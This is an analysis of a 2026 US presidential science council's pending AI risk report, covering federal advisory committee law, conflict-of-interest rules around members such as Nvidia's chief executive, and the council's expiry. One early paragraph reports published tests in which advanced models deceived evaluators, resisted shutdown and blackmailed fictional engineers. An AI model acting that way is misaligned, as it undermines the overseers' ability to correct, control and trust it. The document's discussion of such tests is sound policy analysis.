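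Open-weight models are a hard case for the report's third area. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one that thousands of people have already downloaded. Advice on "model control" that covered only models run by their developers would leave out much of the problem. Zuckerberg's company has released many open-weight models, so he could tell the council a lot about them, but he would not be neutral.

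Wasinger and Yang (2026), in *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, want the task force to prepare for the worst case. They think the argument between safety and innovation is unlikely to end soon, particularly while the United States competes with China. They cite published tests in which advanced models tried to deceive their evaluators, resist being shut down and even blackmail fictional engineers. These tests are good enough to support having a backup plan, but they show what a model can do more clearly than how often it would do it, because they use invented situations, often designed to provoke bad behavior.

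Sunil reports that Democrats in Congress plan bills to require independent testing of advanced AI systems and clarify when companies are liable for harm their products cause. The bills will have difficulty becoming law while Trump is in office, because he has repeatedly rejected mandatory rules for AI. But from January 2027 Democrats will control congressional committees and can call witnesses. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, has said that AI executives should testify under oath. If they do, some PCAST members may have to answer questions about AI risk in Congress before they answer the task force's questions.

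### Whether the report can still arrive in time

By December 5, 2026, 51 of the task force's 120 days had passed. No news seems to have appeared of a draft, a working group or a publication date for PCAST's report.

The remaining ten weeks are enough for a short report if the council starts promptly and relies on existing research. Its members have staff who follow these subjects, the national laboratories could lend specialists, and the 2024 report on critical infrastructure would provide a starting point for one of the three areas. Ten weeks seems too short for a thorough study. Biden's council took six months to complete *Supercharging Research* after he assigned it, even though its working group had already spent five months on AI.

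The council could also report after February, since its authority lasts well beyond the task force's deadline. Trump could extend the task force's work too. A late report might still help Congress or the agencies, but the task force would have made its main recommendations without the advice it requested.

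## The rules on openness, conflicts of interest and expiry

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) in 1972, when outside panels were advising agencies on many kinds of policy and the public often knew little about who sat on them. The act took effect on January 5, 1973, according to the notes in CounselStack's copy of the statute, *FEDERAL · 5 U.S.C. · Chapter 10*. It requires panels to do much of their work in public but doesn't limit what they may recommend. A separate criminal statute covers members who stand to gain from their own advice.

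### What FACA requires

A panel cannot meet or take any other action until the government has filed the panel's charter, a short document that gives its purpose, duties, expected cost, expected number of meetings and end date. The charter of a presidential panel goes to the General Services Administration (GSA), which oversees advisory committees across the government.

The act requires the members to be "fairly balanced" in their points of view, given the panel's job. It also calls for safeguards against improper influence on the advice by the appointing official and special interests.

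Meetings must normally be open. Under GSA's regulations, a notice must appear in the Federal Register at least 15 days ahead, unless it explains the exceptional circumstances that justify a shorter period. Anyone may attend or send a written statement. A federal employee called the designated federal officer approves each meeting, attends it and can end it. The panel must keep detailed minutes, and the public can inspect its reports, drafts and working papers, except material the Freedom of Information Act lets the government withhold.

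This last rule matters for the AI risk report that the Super Intelligence Force requested, because nobody has promised to publish it. If PCAST adopts the report as its own advice, FACA makes it a public record, except for classified or otherwise protected passages.

FACA does not cover groups made up entirely of federal officials. The task force is such a group by Sunil's description, so it can apparently meet in private. Gold reported that it adopted a charter in October, but that is the task force's own document, not a FACA charter or PCAST's charter. Advice from PCAST probably doesn't bring the task force under the act. In a 2005 case about Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, a federal appeals court held that outsiders bring such a group under FACA only if they have a vote or a veto.

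The act also covers only advice from a group. If Trump phones Jensen Huang to ask about chip exports, nobody has to announce the call or take minutes, even though he appointed Huang to PCAST.

### Why the order says "insofar as"

Section 4 of the order gives the president's duties under FACA to the secretary of energy "insofar as" the act "may apply" to PCAST. This wording mostly reflects presidents' long-standing doubt that Congress can control how they get advice, though it looks like an escape clause. The Supreme Court avoided the question in 1989 by reading the act narrowly.

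Biden's order used the same phrase, and his council still followed the act. The summary of PCAST's *Letter to the President on Future Opportunities for Science and Technology* (2025), sent five days before Biden left office, describes the council as "an independent Federal Advisory Committee". Trump's Executive Order 14354 of September 2025 also cites FACA and includes PCAST in a list of advisory committees, so his administration would find it hard to argue that the act doesn't apply to the council at all. It could still argue that the act can't apply to particular activities, such as a private session with the president.

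EO 14354 also seems to have moved the duty to report to Congress on PCAST's advice from the president to Energy Secretary Chris Wright. Trump can reject the advice, but within a year of a public report from a presidential panel, FACA requires the president or a delegate to tell Congress what the president proposes to do about the recommendations, or why he will do nothing. The founding order had kept this one FACA duty for the president. Under the Federal Register text of EO 14354, department heads perform the president's functions under the act for all the listed committees, "notwithstanding the provisions of any other Executive Order", with no exception for reports to Congress.

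Wright also decides whether to close a meeting. Before joining the cabinet, he was on the board of Oklo, and Trump appointed Oklo's chief executive, Jacob DeWitte, to the council. This connection is a reason for Wright to explain any closure fully, though it does not disqualify him from the role.

### Closed sessions and private drafting

Wright can close part of a meeting for reasons listed in another openness law, such as protecting classified information or companies' trade secrets. He must give his reasons in writing, and the rest of the meeting stays open. In June 2026, for example, a Federal Register notice announced a "partially closed meeting" of the committee that advises the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

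PCAST has held closed sessions before. Bureauify's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology Meeting* reproduces a notice of a partially closed meeting under Obama. Notices from his years typically stated that the council might meet privately with the president for about an hour because national defense or foreign policy secrets were likely to come up.

Parts of the AI risk report would also qualify for closed meetings. A discussion of how an AI system could break into a particular water utility should be closed, and a company's account of an unreleased model might qualify too. It would be much harder to justify closing a debate on whether AI companies should pay for the harm their products cause.

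The exception for subcommittees probably keeps more of a panel's work from public view than secrecy rules do. Under GSA's regulations, a subcommittee that reports only to its parent panel does not have to announce its meetings or let the public in. The 2025 order fits this rule closely, since it says that PCAST's subcommittees and technical groups give "preliminary information directly to the PCAST". A group could interview AI companies and write a full draft in private, but the council must then discuss the draft fully in public. If the council adopted the draft without further deliberation, or if the group sent its advice straight to the task force, the group's meetings should have been open.

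Earlier councils could use the same exception, but a panel of busy executives is probably more tempted to leave the real discussion to a private group.

### The present council's charter and notices

The charter of Trump's first-term council is public. The Department of Energy's *Advisory Committee Charter* (2019) says that PCAST "is being reestablished in accordance with" FACA and sets out the council's work. It says the council will advise on "science, technology, and innovation policy", but omits education, which the founding order included.

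No charter for the present council seems to have attracted public notice. One may well exist, because the Department of Energy would have needed it before the meeting it scheduled for November 6, 2026, and such charters normally appear in a GSA database. The department knows the procedure, since its *Advisory Committee Charter* for a newer panel, which advises its Office of Science, follows the same format and describes that panel's duties as "solely advisory". If PCAST has no charter, the act allows it only to prepare and file one.

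Besides its date, the charter would give the council's expected number of meetings and its budget, neither of which is in the order. It might also settle which ethics rules the members must follow.

Biden's council left a longer public record. In September 2021, within days of Biden naming most of the members, a Federal Register notice announced an open virtual meeting. A later notice, *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST)*, announced an open meeting for July 11, 2024, from noon to 5 p.m., to be livestreamed, and listed the designated federal officer and an email address.

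The public record for the present council consists of one announced meeting and its cancellation. The 15-day rule may help explain why the department withdrew the replacement date, November 13, though nobody has given this reason. The department listed that date too late to give 15 days' notice, so it would have needed to claim exceptional circumstances.

The council cannot break the rule on open meetings if it doesn't meet, and FACA sets no minimum number of meetings. Only the order requires the council to meet, and that requirement is unenforceable.

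### What a court could do

FACA is a statute, so the clause in Trump's order that denies anyone enforceable rights doesn't weaken it. But the act gives the public no clear right to sue, and courts have disagreed about which parts of it they can enforce.

Plaintiffs usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging federal agencies. That law applies to the Department of Energy but not to the president, so the order makes it easier to find a defendant by giving the president's FACA duties to the energy secretary.

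Courts are most comfortable enforcing definite duties, such as filing a charter or handing over documents. Fair balance is harder to enforce because a judge has to decide which points of view a panel needs. Some courts have refused to do that, but others have been willing. In 2020, a federal judge in Washington ruled that a national commission on policing had broken the act because all its members came from law enforcement and it had not filed a proper charter or held open meetings. The judge ordered it to stop work until it complied.

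A similar argument could apply to PCAST, whose roster Taylor found weighted toward technology company leaders. The appointees also include a professor and executives from several industries, which would weaken the argument somewhat. But the council has no independent specialist in AI safety, so the argument would be stronger for an assignment such as a report on the accountability of AI companies.

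Winning a lawsuit would not necessarily produce better advice. In 2025 two environmental groups sued the Department of Energy over a small panel that had written a report skeptical of mainstream climate science. The department dissolved the panel within weeks, but the report was already public. Trump could likewise close PCAST and ask the same executives for their opinions individually.

### Special government employees and representatives

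An outside member of an advisory panel usually has the legal status of either a special government employee or a representative. A special government employee gives the government his own best judgment. He counts as a federal employee under the main conflict-of-interest laws, even if he works only a few days a year without pay. A representative speaks for an outside group, such as chip makers or a labor union. He is not a government employee, and those laws don't apply to him because he is expected to argue for his group's interests.

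The order doesn't specify which category PCAST's members belong to. Its membership clause uses the word "representatives", but not necessarily in the technical sense. The Office of Government Ethics, which interprets the conflict rules for the executive branch, looks at whether a member really speaks for a defined group.

Judging by other parts of the order, the members are probably special government employees, unless the charter or the appointment letters specify otherwise. The order calls for members with "expertise", the usual reason for hiring such employees, and provides travel expenses under the rules for people "serving intermittently in the government service". It also doesn't assign any seat to a particular industry.

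The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, warned in 2004 that some agencies wanted experts' independent judgment but appointed them as representatives. As a result, the conflict-of-interest rules did not apply to those experts. The Office of Government Ethics responded with clearer guidance, but agencies still make the first decision about how to classify an expert.

### How the conflict statute works

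The main conflict-of-interest law, 18 U.S.C. 208, makes it a crime for a federal employee to take a substantial part in a government matter that would affect his own finances. Giving advice counts as taking part, so PCAST's lack of decision-making power is no defense. The law also treats some other people's interests as the employee's own, including those of his spouse and any company he works for or helps to direct.

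The statute applies only to a "particular matter", meaning one that focuses on specific people or companies, or on a small, identifiable group of them. A broad question about economic policy doesn't count, even if the employee might gain from the answer.

Members of FACA panels also get an exemption that lets them advise on a matter affecting a whole industry, such as a safety standard for all makers of a vaccine, even if their employer is in that industry. The matter must not affect the employer differently from the rest of the industry, and the exemption doesn't cover a member's shares in the employer. A separate exemption allows shareholdings of up to $25,000 in any one company when the matter affects a whole industry.

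A member with a larger stake must stay out of the matter, sell the shares or get a waiver. The official responsible for appointing someone to a FACA panel can grant a waiver by certifying in writing that the need for the person's services outweighs the potential conflict. This test is looser than the usual one for federal employees, which depends on whether the interest is large enough to affect the integrity of their work. Even a stake worth billions doesn't rule out a waiver for a panel member.

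The public can request copies of waivers, but not most of the information used to decide them. Special government employees on advisory panels normally file confidential financial reports that only ethics officials see, while representatives file none. No waiver for any of the 13 appointees seems to be publicly known.

### An example: Nvidia's chief executive and chip exports

Suppose the co-chairs ask the council which AI chips American companies should be free to sell to China. Huang knows as much about the subject as anyone, but he also runs Nvidia, the company with the most at stake, and his shares in it are worth many billions of dollars.

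If he is a special government employee, the outcome depends on how the co-chairs phrase the question.

| Question for the council | Is it a "particular matter"? | What Huang could do |
|---|---|---|
| How can the United States keep its lead in AI? | Probably not, because it affects a huge range of people and companies | Take part |
| Which AI chips should companies be free to sell to China? | Probably, because it focuses on a few chip makers | Take part only with a waiver |
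| Should Nvidia get a license to sell one chip to one Chinese customer? | Yes, because it concerns a specific company | Stay out, unless he got a waiver that would be very hard to justify |

In the middle case, the exemption for panel members isn't enough, because it doesn't cover his shares. It could cover the interest that comes from his job if the rule would affect all chip makers alike. But Nvidia sells far more AI chips than its rivals, so a limit on powerful chips might well have a distinct effect on it.

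An official who wanted to give Huang a waiver could argue that the council only advises, that everybody knows about his interest, and that few people understand as well as he does what a given chip can do. These are decent reasons to hear from him, but weak reasons to let him help shape the recommendation. The council could ask him to explain the technology and then leave the room, and it could get much of the same knowledge from engineers who own no Nvidia stock. Relying on Lisa Su of AMD instead would not solve the problem, because she has the same kind of conflict.

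If Huang is a representative, he could take part in all three discussions without a waiver, but other members would at least know that he was speaking for an industry. FACA's balance rule would then matter more, because a panel that hears from chip makers should also hear from people who want tighter limits.

The broad question in the first row shows a weakness in the statute. A report on keeping America's lead in AI could include a chapter on the benefits of selling more chips abroad. Ethics officials could treat that chapter as a separate matter, but only if they noticed it. Co-chairs who wanted to avoid conflict-of-interest problems could keep their questions general.

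### Criticism from Congress and the replies

Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, was one of PCAST's earliest critics. In a letter that also objected to Trump's proposed research budget for fiscal 2026, she asked for transparency about the council and wrote that it "has not articulated or undertaken any public efforts" to preserve American leadership. The administration doesn't seem to have replied publicly. Trump later appointed members, which addressed part of the complaint but not the lack of public work.

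Democrats have criticized David Sacks more directly. In 2025, while he was the White House adviser on AI and crypto, the administration gave him waivers that let him work on both subjects although he and his investment firm kept related holdings. Senator Elizabeth Warren called this a conflict of interest. The White House replied that he had followed the ethics rules, and Sacks denied that he was profiting from the job. The waivers partly answer the criticism, because they made his participation lawful and the public could read them. But they left the financial interest in place, and the official who judged that the government should accept it worked for the same president as Sacks.

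Those waivers concerned his earlier post. If Sacks now co-chairs PCAST as a private investor, he would normally need a new appointment and a new ethics review. Neither appears to be public.

Congress has also been investigating Nvidia over matters well beyond PCAST. Huang resigned as the company's chief executive in November 2026 after revelations about his relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. The board reinstated him on November 23, less than two weeks later, according to *Congress Presses Ahead with Nvidia National Security Investigations* (McKenzie, 2026). The government had assured the board that his return would pose no national security risk, and Trump had personally intervened on his behalf. Congressional committees still planned to question Nvidia executives about chip exports and possible security breaches.

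PBS News' *Top Trump economic adviser downplays security risk of Huang affair* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, defended the administration's actions on two television programs on November 29. His defense concerned Huang's return to Nvidia and didn't address whether Huang should advise the president on AI through a federal panel.

Jensen Huang's seat on PCAST doesn't depend on his job at Nvidia, because Trump appointed him as an individual. There seem to be no reports that he has left the council or that Trump has asked him to. CBS News' *Jensen Huang said he wasn't sure if he still has security clearance* (2026) reports that his clearance ended when he resigned and that the government had not restored it as of December 4. Until it does, he can't see the classified evidence for the AI risk report. The co-chairs could request a new clearance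 decision for him under the order, but that would be awkward after the past month.

Any further pressure will probably come from the new Congress. AIP reported before the midterm elections that Democrats planned to investigate the conduct of the Department of Energy's leaders, among others. A committee chair can demand PCAST's charter, its members' ethics status and any waivers without first persuading a judge.

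### When the council ends

Section 5 of the 2025 order ends PCAST on January 23, 2027, two years after it was issued, "unless extended by the President". The limit follows the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), which ends most advisory committees after two years unless renewed.

Trump has extended the council to September 30, 2027, through EO 14354. This replaces the expiry date in the founding order, which was 250 days earlier.

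Trump renewed the council, which was eight months old and had no outside members, as part of a routine renewal of the whole list of committees. The renewal was due because Biden's equivalent order, reproduced in the Federal Register's *Continuance of Certain Federal Advisory Committees and Amendments to Other Executive Orders* (2023), ran out on September 30, 2025. The extension is therefore no sign that Trump was pleased with the council's work or had plans for it in AI.

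The extension still matters for AI because it lets PCAST keep working for more than seven months after the Super Intelligence Force's deadline. The task force's 120-day period ends on February 12, 2027, or as early as January 31 if the count began with Trump's announcement on October 4, 2026. Under the original termination clause, PCAST would have expired 8 to 20 days before the deadline.

The meeting schedule is tighter. To approve the risk report at an open meeting on February 12, the council would have to publish a notice by January 28, and earlier if the task force is to have time to read the report. AIP noted that most federal funding was due to expire on December 12, 2026. If Congress let it lapse, the Department of Energy might have to stop supporting the council during the shutdown, even though the council would still legally exist.

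PCAST expires in September 2027 unless Trump renews it again, and FACA would then require a new charter. He can end it sooner by revoking his order. If he let it lapse, he would have to find another committee for its two statutory roles.
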